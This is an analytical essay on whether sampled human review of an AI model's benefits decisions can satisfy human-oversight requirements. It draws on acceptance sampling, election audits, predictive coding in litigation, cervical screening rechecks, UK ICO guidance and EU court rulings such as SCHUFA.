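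Gaube and colleagues would not accept sampling alone either. They define oversight as including one or more people who monitor the system and intervene, and they argue that it often needs at least three layers. People in the real-time layer can stop or change a single output before it does harm. The systemic layer, where sampling mostly belongs, involves watching for patterns and retraining or redesigning the system. The compliance layer involves enforcing legal and contractual duties.

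Anyone arguing that statistical evidence can be enough therefore has to rely on researchers who do not reach that conclusion. Baum and Laux do not require overseers to read every file, but they still require people who are able to step in. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* accepts experiments as evidence of compliance, but the experiments would test whether overseers catch errors. It also warns that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant. These three papers are also not fully independent, because Baum is an author on all three and Langer and Laux are each authors on two.

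Among officials, Spain's AESIA comes closest to accepting statistical evidence as enough. Its guideline does not call for a person in every decision cycle, but AESIA, like the others, still requires a human presence. Official support for sampling is clearer outside the AI Act, in fields where regulators and judges had to decide how much checking was enough.

### A careful sample or a quick look at everything

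The argument relies on the practical claim that a careful review of some files prevents more harm than a hurried review of all of them. Whether this is true depends on what kind of mistakes the model makes.

Suppose the agency has 500 hours of caseworkers' time to review 10,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong. Caseworkers could spend three minutes on every file, or half an hour on each of 1,000 files chosen at random. The random sample would contain about 10 of the wrong decisions, and careful caseworkers might find 9 of them. A quick review of every file doesn't have to be very good to match that, because it only needs to catch 9 of the 100 wrong decisions.

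*Technological advances* (Castanon, 2020), a review of the Welsh cervical screening programme, describes how British laboratories in the 1990s chose a way to recheck smears for early signs of cancer. They could recheck 10% of the slides that the first screener had called negative, at normal speed, or give every negative or inadequate slide a second look lasting 60 seconds. The second option was recommended because studies had found it just as sensitive in preventing missed cases. By 1999, all the laboratories in Wales and 96% of those in England worked this way, although the time they spent on each slide varied.

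This is evidence against the simple version of the agency's claim, though benefit files differ from slides. A trained screener may spot abnormal cells in a minute, but a caseworker probably can't compare four payslips with an income rule in three, and may just approve the model's answer, as reviewers in experiments often do. If the hurried caseworkers catch only 2 of the 100 errors, carefully reviewing a sample would catch far more. An agency would have to measure both catch rates to know which arrangement protects people better.

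Sampling works much better when many errors have the same cause. Suppose that 60 of the 100 wrong decisions come from the mistake about seasonal workers' wages. The sample of 1,000 will include about 6 of them. A caseworker with half an hour for each file has a fair chance of noticing the pattern, and the agency can then search its records for everyone with summer-only wages and find the other 54. Hurried reviewers might correct a few of the same files without noticing that they share a cause. The other 40 errors each have a separate cause. The sample will include about 4 of them, and it will not help the remaining 36 claimants.

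So the best argument for a careful sample applies to recurring faults, and it depends on the agency then searching its other files for the same faults. An agency that corrected only the sampled files would lose most of the benefit.

### Holding the batch until the sample passes

Reviewing a sample before sending out any decisions fits the argument better than the monthly audits discussed earlier. The model decides 10,000 claims, but the agency holds the decision letters. Reviewers who can't see the model's answers then decide a random 300 of the claims. If all their decisions match the model's, the agency sends all the letters. If even one differs, caseworkers go through all 10,000 claims. Factories use similar rules, called acceptance sampling, to decide whether to ship a batch of goods.

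The timing lets people stop a decision before it takes effect, which removes a serious objection to sampling. The rule also ties the measurement to an action, unlike the one-off agreement study.

A batch with 1% wrong decisions has about a 5% chance of passing with a clean sample of 300, and one with 0.1% has about a 74% chance. The table assumes that reviewers recognise every error in the sample and that caseworkers correct every error in a batch that fails.

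| Wrong decisions among 10,000 | Chance that the batch passes | Average number of wrong decisions sent out | Average number of files people review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 7 | 2,800 |
| 33 | 37% | 12 | 6,400 |
| 100 | 5% | 5 | 9,500 |
| 500 | almost none | almost none | 10,000 |

The third column is the agency's best statistical argument. The average number of wrong decisions that reach claimants never rises much above 12 in 10,000, however bad the model is, because when the model is poor, nearly every batch fails and people do the work. Hurried approval of every file sets no such limit. The rule also tests each new batch, so the agency doesn't have to trust the vendor's accuracy figures or its own study from last year.

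As the last column shows, the rule saves much labour only if the model is already extremely accurate. With the 95% agreement rate from the agency's study, a batch would pass about once in five million attempts, so caseworkers would end up reviewing every file. This design makes statistical evidence most defensible, but it is of no practical use to the agency unless many of the disputes in its study turn out to be the caseworkers' own mistakes.

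If reviewers wrongly dispute 1% of correct decisions, a batch from a perfect model will fail 95% of the time. The agency would therefore need a panel to settle each dispute before counting it as an error, and the panel would know that upholding one would commit its colleagues to reviewing thousands more files. Reviewers may also share the model's mistakes. If they share half of them, a batch with 100 wrong decisions passes 22% of the time instead of 5%. The rule has to specify in advance what happens after a failure, because a manager who keeps drawing another 300 files without changing anything has about a 50% chance of getting a batch with 100 errors through within 14 tries.

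Even if everyone follows the rule, a passing sample doesn't help anyone whose case the model got wrong. The batch passed because reviewers found no errors in the sample, so any wrong decisions are in the files nobody read, and the agency sends them all out.

Caseworkers could instead review every refusal before it goes out. In the earlier example, the model refused about 500 of 10,000 claims, so this would take only 200 more reviews than the sample of 300. The agency could release the grants at once, so that nobody waited for money, and sample them for overpayments. This works well for a scheme with few refusals, but it uses sampling only for the decisions that claimants are least likely to complain about.

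### Election audits

A risk-limiting audit of an election works much like batch release. Before the result becomes final, officials compare randomly chosen paper ballots with the machines' records of them. The method caps the chance that the audit confirms a wrong winner. In 2017 Colorado became the first US state to carry out such audits statewide.

Suppose a candidate in a two-way race leads by 10 percentage points. A machine that gives one ballot to the wrong candidate changes the margin by two votes, so the reported winner can be wrong only if the machines misread at least 5% of the ballots. If they did, the chance that 59 random ballots would all match the machine records is 0.95 to the 59th power, or just under 5%. Fifty-nine matching ballots are therefore enough to limit the risk of confirming the wrong winner to 5%. With a lead of one point, officials need 598 matching ballots. The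 sample sizes are the same for a town and a large state. Real audits use more complex formulas that tolerate some mismatches, but the principle is the same. If the evidence stays too weak, officials draw more ballots and, if necessary, count every ballot by hand.

Sampling is acceptable here because the audit only checks who won. A machine could misread 4% of the ballots in the example without changing the winner, and no voter would lose anything the audit is meant to protect. But if a benefits agency wrongly refuses 4% of its claimants, those people go without money, however well the agency treated everyone else.

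Officials don't have to correct individual misread ballots either, unless the audit leads to a full hand count. The part of the audit that does carry over is its fixed response to bad results, which ends with that full count. An agency that adopted batch release would need to make the same commitment and have the staff to carry it out.

### Machine review of documents in lawsuits

In US lawsuits, each side may have to search millions of its own documents and hand over the relevant ones. Lawyers once read them all. In predictive coding, senior lawyers label a few thousand documents, and software learns from their choices and scores the rest.

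Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, was the first US judge to approve the method. His ruling in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (Peck, 2012) concerned a sex discrimination claim against an advertising group with about three million electronic documents to search. Both sides had agreed that the defendant could use predictive coding but disagreed about how. The protocol started with a random sample of 2,399 documents, the number the standard formula gives for a collection of that size at 95% confidence and a margin of error of two percentage points. After adding other documents to train the software, the defendant's lawyers would run seven rounds of testing, with at least 500 documents in each. They would then check another 2,399 documents, chosen at random from those the software had discarded, to see whether it had missed anything highly relevant.

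Peck accepted the method because it promised to be "significantly better than the alternatives without nearly as much cost". He told the parties that perfection was not the aim. US procedural rules ask courts to keep the cost of a search in proportion to the case, which gave him a legal basis for accepting some missed documents in exchange for a cheaper process. The defendant proposed to stop after reviewing the 40,000 highest-scoring documents, at about $5 each, but Peck refused to set the number in advance because the right stopping point would depend on what the statistics showed. He also said that he could order more rounds if the software had not stabilized after seven.

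The plaintiffs objected to Peck's orders, but a district judge upheld them in April 2012, according to eDiscovery Law's *District Court Judge Adopts Orders Approving Use of Predictive Coding*. Mondaq's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* cites *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015) as another ruling that allowed machine review. When that article was published, no court had declared it reasonable to let generative AI decide which documents a party must hand over.

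In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, the company planned to let a generative AI tool called Relativity aiR make the final decision on each document. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal Magistrate Judge Treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR Workflow as TAR*, magistrate judge Laurel Beeler denied all three of the plaintiffs' demands concerning the tool on 30 June 2026. She treated it as a form of technology-assisted review, a category that includes predictive coding and was already covered by the parties' protocol. Her order binds no other court. New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026) attributes LinkedIn's success to the process around the tool, including sampling and validation. Some litigants still prefer separate rules, as ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) shows with *James v. Cerebras Systems*, where the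 agreed protocol governs generative AI as its own category of review.

These rulings come closest to official approval of the agency's approach. Peck and Beeler let a machine sort more material than people could at a reasonable price, and lawyers used samples to show that it worked well enough. However, the lawyers were verifying a collection of documents. Even if a final sample of 2,399 discarded documents contained no relevant ones, by the rule of three there could still be about 2,500 among the two million discarded. A court can accept that because several documents often prove the same fact and losing one rarely decides a case, whereas a refusal letter decides whether its recipient gets the money.

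The plaintiffs in *Da Silva Moore* were also better placed to get an error corrected than a benefits claimant would be. The defendant agreed to show them every document it used for training and testing, except privileged ones, including those it had labelled irrelevant. They had lawyers and a technical consultant to review the documents, and a judge who was ready to order more work. *Schulte* gives the opposing party less information. DLA Piper (2026) reads the decision as indicating that a party need not disclose detailed performance figures unless its opponent shows a specific deficiency. If a benefits agency could rely on the same rule, a claimant would have to find a fault in the sampling before seeing the results.

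### Cervical smears

The American rule on cervical smears is a closer comparison, because each slide belongs to a patient. US federal regulations (eCFR) require laboratories to review slides from at least 10% of the cases that their screeners have called negative. Some of these cases must come from patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer, and the rest must be chosen at random. A suitably qualified person must finish the review before the laboratory reports the results of the selected cases.

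*Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories* (1997), from the federal health agency CDC, explains the reasoning. More than 99% of negative results are correct, so rechecking them all would find few errors. Patients are also supposed to return for regular tests, so a later test can catch a lesion that an earlier one missed. If a laboratory misses a quarter of lesions and the misses are independent, the chance of missing a lesion in all three of a patient's yearly tests is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or 1.6%.

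Random rechecks can thus measure a laboratory's error rate without protecting each patient. In an example from the CDC, a laboratory screens 1,000 slides and finds 20 abnormal ones. A recheck of the other 980 finds 5 more. The laboratory has missed 5 of 25, a false-negative rate of 20%, and a higher rate may call for an investigation. A random 10% recheck would cover only 98 of the 980 slides and would miss all five abnormal ones about 59% of the time, but enough of these rechecks would together give a fair estimate of the laboratory's rate. The estimate has to leave out rechecks of high-risk cases, because only random rechecks can give the rate.

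Even as a measurement, the recheck has a serious weakness, because it can miss most of the errors it is meant to count. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009) cites a trial in which people who rechecked negative slides found only 30% of the missed cases at the mildest level of abnormality, and none at more serious levels. According to the paper, most US laboratories report catching well over 95% of abnormal slides, but large blinded studies found that they catch about 80%. If the second screener in the CDC's example had caught only 30% of what the first one missed, the real number of missed cases would be about 17, and the false-negative rate about 45%.

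Renshaw and colleagues used a different method in a Montreal laboratory. Before each of 51,792 slides was screened normally, a colleague looked at it quickly and recorded a verdict, which the main screener did not see. The researchers could then count how many of the slides found to be abnormal the quick look had missed, and correct for it. By this measure, the laboratory caught 85% of abnormal cases in one period and 88% in the next, while individual screeners ranged from 64% to 100%. A benefits agency that reports a clean sample would likewise have to know how often its reviewers miss errors.

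The regulation combines the 10% recheck with other safeguards. A supervisor confirms every slide that a screener calls abnormal. No one may screen more than 100 slides in 24 hours. The laboratory must also set a personal limit for each screener, based partly on the rechecks, and reassess it at least every six months. When a patient turns out to have a serious lesion or cancer, the laboratory reviews that patient's negative slides from the previous five years. If it finds a significant discrepancy that affects current care, it must tell the patient's doctor and issue an amended report. Outsiders also check the laboratories. In the 1990s, an independent contractor rescreened at least 0.1% of a laboratory's yearly slides, and never fewer than 100, in special surveys.

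The rule accepts sampling for results that matter to individuals, and it provides a way to reopen an old result. But in the basic arrangement, a trained person has already examined every slide before a sample is reviewed again. If the benefits agency let its model decide alone, people would review only the sampled claims.

Wales later moved closer to what the agency wants. From October 2012, its laboratories used a computer system to analyse images of slides. Castanon reports that only about 20% of the samples the system identified as negative needed a manual quality check before the laboratory issued the report. A public service was therefore sending patients most of a machine's negative results without such a check. People still handled the rest, and, like the American rule, the system operated in a programme that invited patients back every few years.

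In 1993, a hospital laboratory in Rhode Island closed temporarily after inspectors found serious deficiencies, and the hospital had almost 30,000 slides reviewed. The laboratory had been right in 99.4% of cases. The CDC cites this as evidence that a complete review is rarely worth the effort. At that rate, however, about 180 slides had the wrong result, and a review of only a tenth of the slides would have found about 18 of them.

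### A retinal diagnosis without a doctor

The precedent most like the agency's plan is IDx-DR, a system that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in April 2018. It was the first device the FDA allowed to give a screening result of this kind without a clinician interpreting the images. Staff in an ordinary doctor's office take the photographs, and the system either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months, with no routine sampling of its decisions.

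The FDA relied on a trial with 900 patients at ten primary care sites. Expert graders at a separate centre judged whether each patient had more than mild disease, and the researchers compared their judgments with the system's. The system correctly identified roughly 87% of patients who had more than mild disease and 90% of those who did not. The FDA had reason to accept some errors, because many people with diabetes never get their yearly eye examination and would often have had no test without the system.

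This study was much better than the benefits agency's. It reported missed cases and false alarms separately, so a system that called everyone healthy would have failed. The graders also had better images than the system did. Suppose 1,000 people take the test and 200 have the disease. The system will miss about 26 of those 200 and send about 80 healthy people to a specialist. A regulator that sees both numbers can decide whether they are tolerable.

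The FDA's authorisation shows that a regulator can let a machine give individual results based on measured agreement with experts. However, the FDA was deciding whether to allow a product on the market, and did not have to decide whether a trial could count as human oversight. Under the AI Act, such evidence would count mainly towards the accuracy requirement, which is separate from oversight.

Differences in follow-up also limit the comparison. A specialist examines the patients whom the system refers, so a person soon corrects a false alarm. The 26 missed patients have to wait for their next test, but it should come within a year, and the disease usually develops slowly enough for that to help. A claimant whom the model wrongly refuses has no second review scheduled and still has to pay rent the next month. To rely on this precedent, the agency would have to send refusals to a caseworker,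 as the clinic sends suspected disease to a specialist, and let the model act alone only when it grants a claim.

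## The case that each affected person needs a human reviewer

The regulators and judges who accepted sampling in those fields did not have to decide whether a person had taken part in each decision. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), considered that question in draft guidance of 31 March 2026, and its answer goes against the benefits agency. The ICO says that ad hoc spot-checking is not sufficient, because the decisions nobody checks have no meaningful human involvement.

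### The UK test

The guidance interprets the UK GDPR, the version of the EU regulation that the UK kept after Brexit. In the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, Parliament replaced its Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The statute says little about what makes involvement meaningful, except that organisations must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the relevant chapter of the draft, offers five criteria. The person involved should:

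- assess and review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The list is not exhaustive. The ICO expects reviewers to apply it every time they make a decision about a person, and wants organisations to record how the person was involved.

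A human must be involved before the organisation applies the decision, while someone can still change it. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's system decides in real time whether to offer customers a higher credit limit, and staff look at a case only if the customer challenges the result. The ICO finds no meaningful human involvement in this process. Monthly audits of letters that have already gone out would fail for the same reason.

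Designing the system does not count either, because the designers finish their work long before the system decides anything about a real person and so cannot change a specific outcome. For example, the agency's specialists chose the training files, tested the model and approved the 95% study before the seasonal worker applied.

The ICO treats simple rules differently. If a business decides in advance which payment cards to accept, the ICO regards that as a human decision that a machine applies. A benefits agency might be able to rely on this if it automatically turned down everyone above a fixed savings limit, but it could not if it used a model to evaluate someone's irregular earnings. One of the ICO's examples of a solely automated decision is a system that works out whether a person is entitled to a social security benefit and how much to pay.

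Batch release is a harder case. The agency holds 10,000 letters until reviewers have decided a random 300 of the claims. The review happens early enough, and the manager who releases the batch has the authority to stop any letter in it. But nobody has looked at the facts of the other 9,700 claims, so those decisions fail the fifth criterion. The ICO's objection to "ad hoc" checks also applies here, because the ICO objects that some decisions go unchecked, and a planned sample still leaves decisions unchecked. A lawyer for the agency could fairly reply that a random sample with a fixed rule for failures isn't "ad hoc", but that reading overlooks the reason for the objection.

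The agency may have slightly more room on the criteria than on the timing. The ICO separates legal requirements from good practice by using "must", "should" or "could", as the journalist Rijo (2026) mentions in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*. The draft uses "must" for the timing of the involvement and for making it active, but "should" for the five criteria.

All of this could still change, because the guidance is not yet final. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on the draft on 29 May. In August, Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026) reported that final guidance was due that summer. DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) records that a new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions and powers on 30 September. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026),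 a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still describes the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

The same report also lists a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions as future work. Arnold & Porter do not expect the code to take effect until 2027. It will carry more weight than the guidance, because courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases. The Secretary of State could settle the matter sooner or differently under Article 22D, by making regulations that list cases in which human involvement does or does not count as meaningful.

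### Reviewed if successful, automated if rejected

Along with the draft, the ICO published a study of how employers use automated tools to screen job applicants. The study covered over 30 employers, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*, and the ICO spoke with them between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*.

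The ICO's chapter *Meaningful human involvement* concludes that the employers' tools were often making the decisions in practice. Most of the employers thought the tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and chose who went through to the next stage. However, the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. Employers also could not consistently show what they had done to stop managers relying too much on the scores when there were many applications.

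The ICO's case study involves a tool that rates each candidate red, amber or green and gives the manager a copy of the candidate's answers. The manager is trained to review every score, but in practice concentrates on the green candidates, reviews some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button for each. A successful candidate in the same process may have had a careful human assessment.

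An average would hide this. Suppose 1,000 people apply, and the manager spends ten minutes on each of 200 green candidates, four minutes on each of 150 amber ones and three seconds on each of 500 red ones, and never opens the other 150 amber files. The average is more than two and a half minutes per candidate, which seems reasonable, but 650 of the applicants got three seconds or less.

Reuben Binns and Michael Veale point out in *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), an article on Article 22 of the EU's GDPR, that a process can have adequate human input overall and still be fully automated for some of the people who go through it. An early automated step can also rule out an outcome before any human sees the file. So whether a decision is solely automated has to be determined for each person, as the ICO does with the red candidates.

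The study covers too few employers to show how common the practice is across the economy. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 UK human resources and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely. By contrast, the ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), reports that in 2024 only 1% of UK businesses handling digitised personal data said they used automated decision-making. It suggests the figure is low partly because many organisations classify their systems as analytics or decision support, a classification that the recruitment study gives some reason to doubt.

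Caseworkers at the benefits agency could do the opposite of the hiring managers, reviewing every refusal and letting the model grant claims alone. Under the draft, the grants would still be solely automated decisions with legal effects, because approving a benefit affects a person's rights as much as refusing it does. A grant can also be too low. If a claimant receives £60 a week instead of the £90 they are due, the agency still records a grant, and the claimant may not know that anything is wrong.

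### What happens when nobody was involved

In the UK, failing the test does not usually make a decision unlawful. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, sums up the reform as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". It took effect on 5 February 2026 and does not apply to earlier decisions. For decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, the position is now as follows:

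| How the organisation makes the decision | Legal position in the UK |
|---|---|
| With meaningful human involvement | The special rules on automated decisions do not apply; the rest of data protection law does |
| Solely automated, without special category data | Allowed, with the safeguards in Article 22C |
| Solely automated, with special category data such as health records | Allowed only with explicit consent, or where a contract makes it necessary or the law requires or authorises it and a substantial public interest condition is also met; the safeguards apply too |
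| Solely automated, with "recognised legitimate interest" as the legal basis for using the data | Not allowed |

Article 22C gives the person information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention on request, and a way to contest the result. According to Slaughter and May, a law firm, the draft requires organisations to explain the actual outcome and the aspects of the person's case that influenced it, not just repeat a general privacy notice. An organisation that breaks these rules can be fined up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

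A UK agency can therefore either put a caseworker on every claim or accept that the model decides alone and provide the safeguards. The ICO gives employers the same choice. If the agency lets the model decide alone, it no longer needs to claim that its 95% agreement rate amounts to human involvement. The study would still be useful evidence that the system is accurate and fair, which data protection law requires separately. Disability claims are more difficult because they depend on health records. To automate those decisions, the agency would need either the claimant's explicit consent or a law that requires or authorises the automated decision.

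So the clearest official rejection of sampled review comes from a country where the agency often doesn't need a human reviewer until a claimant asks for one. How well this protects people depends on who asks. In the agency's study, reviewers disagreed with half of the model's refusals, or about 250 in every 10,000 claims. If one in five of those 250 claimants asked for a human review, the other 200 would get none, though their refusals were wrong or doubtful. The 50 who asked would tend to be people who understood the letter, had the energy to dispute it, or knew someone who could help.

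### The stricter rule in the EU

The EU has kept the older approach, in which failing the test has heavier consequences. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21), the Court of Justice read GDPR Article 22 as a prohibition in principle that applies whether or not the person objects. The only exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A benefits agency would normally need a law that authorises the decision and contains suitable measures to protect claimants.

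An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", according to guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in February 2018 and that the European Data Protection Board, their joint body, later endorsed. If someone routinely applies machine-generated profiles to people without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. Oversight has to be more than a "token gesture", and the person carrying it out needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The UK's criteria largely derive from these guidelines but give more detail on training and timing.

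SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, gave a lender a low score for a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the bureau would escape Article 22 and the lender would not have the information needed to explain the score, which would leave a gap in protection.

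The Court relied on a finding by the German court that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. A claimant could therefore use an agency's high acceptance rate against it. Suppose caseworkers see the model's recommendation first and approve 98% of the refusals it recommends. The agency might present that as evidence that the model is good, while a claimant could present it as evidence that the outcome draws strongly on the model and that the caseworkers add little. The figure is consistent with both. A blind agreement rate doesn't expose the agency in the same way, but it also doesn't show that anyone took part in the real decisions.

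The Court had been more explicit about individual review in June 2022, in a case that the Belgian group Ligue des droits humains brought over air passengers' data (C-817/19). An EU directive allows police units to compare passengers' records with databases and preset criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The Court upheld the system only on a narrow reading of the directive. Officers must review each match individually, by non-automated means, before anyone acts on it, and clear rules must keep these reviews consistent. If an officer's result differs from the automated one, the authorities must give preference to the officer's. The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that could change the criteria without human intervention.

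The error rate helps explain this strictness. Figures before the Court indicated that in 2018 and 2019, individual review found at least five out of six people flagged by the automated comparison to be false matches. Reviewing only a sample could not have protected the flagged passengers outside it, because each false match was a different person who might have been questioned at an airport unless a reviewer caught the error.

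But the ruling does not require a human to review everyone. Officers review the matches, and the far larger number of passengers who are not matched get no review. The agency's refusals resemble the matches, since they are the small group facing harm and the machine's output is often uncertain for them. The case therefore supports having a caseworker review every refusal more strongly than it supports having one review every claim. It also concerns a directive with its own review requirement, so it cannot settle what Article 22 or the AI Act requires of a benefits agency.

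Later decisions have applied these ideas to companies. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's dismissal of drivers for suspected fraud. Uber said staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found it had not shown that their role was much more than symbolic. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), where a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. It held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. An agency that told a refused claimant only that its model usually agrees with caseworkers would explain nothing about the claimant's own file.

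The largest penalty came in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists Article 22 and the duty to inform people as the legal grounds. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. Uber's systems could suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said these decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human". Uber said it would appeal. The authority objected to the lack of adequate human review before drivers lost their accounts, so the case gives little guidance on how much review would have been enough.

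EU law may also move closer to the UK's. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to say when solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The grounds would stay the same, but an organisation could rely on the contract ground even if a human could have made the decision. The proposal is separate from the law that postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, October 2026) still described Article 22 as a restriction on these decisions. Meanwhile, the European Data Protection Board has chosen automated recruitment as the topic of its joint enforcement action for 2027, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*.

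### Why a person might be owed a human decision

The legal sources mostly assume that human involvement is worth having, but Binns gives a reason in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2020). He defines individual justice as the idea that each case should be assessed on its own merits, without generalising from other cases. A model trained on past claims cannot do this, because it works by generalising from them. More data may give it finer categories, such as seasonal workers with two children, but it still treats the claimant as a member of a category. Binns concludes that only human judgment can serve individual justice.

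A caseworker can notice relevant facts that the model's inputs leave out. Suppose a seasonal worker's payslips show a fourth month of wages, and a handwritten note on one explains that the extra money is an old debt the employer paid late. A model with no field for late payments will count it as new income. A caseworker can read the note and decide what the rule is meant to achieve in such a case. Comparing the model's decisions with those of human reviewers on a sample of other cases could not help this worker if nobody else's circumstances were the same.

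On this view, a claimant is owed more than accuracy. Even if the model were right 99.9% of the time, someone in the remaining 0.1% could fairly complain that nobody had considered their circumstances.

Binns acknowledges that individual justice has drawbacks. It can conflict with consistency, since two caseworkers with discretion may treat similar claimants differently. If caseworkers look closely only at claims from people who write persuasive letters, discretion also gives those people another advantage. The case for individual justice is also stronger for some rules than for others. A caseworker has something to judge when a decision depends on whether a refusal would cause undue hardship, but there is much less to individualise when applying a savings limit, and most claimants would probably care more that the calculation is correct.

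Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, connect the argument to the AI Act. They suggest that human oversight may make decisions fairer by correcting errors and bias, making someone accountable, and bringing in empathy for a person's circumstances. They give the example of a teacher who asks why a student keeps failing and learns that the student has an undiagnosed condition or looks after siblings at home. A system that applied the same standard to everyone would penalise the student. Corrêa and colleagues cite the SCHUFA and passenger-data rulings as evidence that the Court already links human intervention with fairness. However, they find that the AI Act only partly supports these aims, with gaps that include a lack of rules on how long oversight should last.

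Part of the disagreement over sampling comes from the number of different jobs that people expect a human to do. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguish nine. Five of them matter most to the benefits agency, and a sample would serve some much better than others:

| Role of the human | What it would mean at the agency | Could sampled review do it? |
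|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catching the model's mistakes | Yes for recurring faults, if staff then search for similar files |
| Resilience | Taking over or stopping the system in an emergency | Partly; a sample can raise the alarm, but someone must be able to act |
| Justificatory | Giving reasons that make a decision legitimate | Only for the sampled claims |
| Dignitary | Treating the claimant as a person and not as an object | Only for the sampled claims |
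| Accountability | Having someone who answers for the outcome | Yes for the system as a whole, less clearly for one refusal |

The other four are slowing a process down, preserving human jobs, helping users deal with the system, and serving as a sign that someone has acted on a problem. Crootof and colleagues argue that lawmakers often call for a human without saying which of these roles the person should fill, and then set the person up to fail. They also warn that pairing a human with a machine may combine the weaknesses of both just as easily as the strengths.

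Supporters of sampling usually assume that human review is meant to correct errors, and whether sampling does this well enough is a question of evidence. Someone who thinks every claimant is owed a reviewer may be concerned with dignity or with explaining the decision to the claimant, and a higher agreement rate will not change that person's mind. Article 14 of the EU AI Act partly supports sampling because it focuses on reducing risk. But the risks it covers include those to fundamental rights, and the EU's Charter includes dignity among these rights, so correcting errors cannot be the only purpose of oversight that the Act allows for.

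### Doubts about the right itself

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, rejected a general right to a human decision in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He considered four possible grounds for it: that human decisions are more accurate across the population, that people have an interest in taking part and receiving reasons, that machine decisions are not reasoned or individual enough, and that machines burden others. He found none of them sufficient. A person may be less accurate than a machine, may also rely on stereotypes, and may be unable to give the true reasons for a decision.

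Instead, Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision that people could enforce in court. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. For example, about 90% of the claimants to whom it gives a 90% chance of being eligible should be eligible. Under such a right, statistical tests would be central to the agency's duty to its claimants.

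The agency's study would still fall short because it measured agreement, not correctness. Calibration also describes a group rather than each person in it. Suppose the model gives 1,000 people a 90% chance of eligibility and 900 of them are eligible. The model is perfectly calibrated for that group, even if all 50 seasonal workers in it are eligible and the agency refuses them all because of the model's cut-off. Extending Huq's right to smaller groups would help these workers, but not a person whose problem no one else shares.

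Binns and Huq disagree partly over what caseworkers do in practice. A caseworker who thinks "another seasonal worker" and applies the usual answer gives the claimant a human decision but not much individual justice. If the caseworker instead reads the payslip and the note, the claimant gets something the model could not have provided. Binns's argument depends on ordinary claimants getting this second kind of review, not only the few whose cases reach a tribunal.

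### A reviewer in name only

The strongest reply to the case for individual review is that a nominal reviewer offers the affected person nothing. A caseworker who approves 400 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has about 68 seconds for each. If the caseworker approves a model's refusal, the claimant gets the same decision the model would have sent, slightly later and under the caseworker's name. Reviewers also tend to defer to machines, so they may catch very few errors.

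The claimant can even end up worse off if the agency persuades the regulator that a caseworker was meaningfully involved, because the decision then falls outside the UK's rules on automated decisions and the claimant loses the safeguards in Article 22C. An ordinary right of appeal under benefits law may remain, but the agency would no longer owe an explanation or a human review under that article. A claimant may therefore be better protected when the agency acknowledges that a decision is automated, and the claimant can challenge it in practice, than when a caseworker has the file open for a minute.

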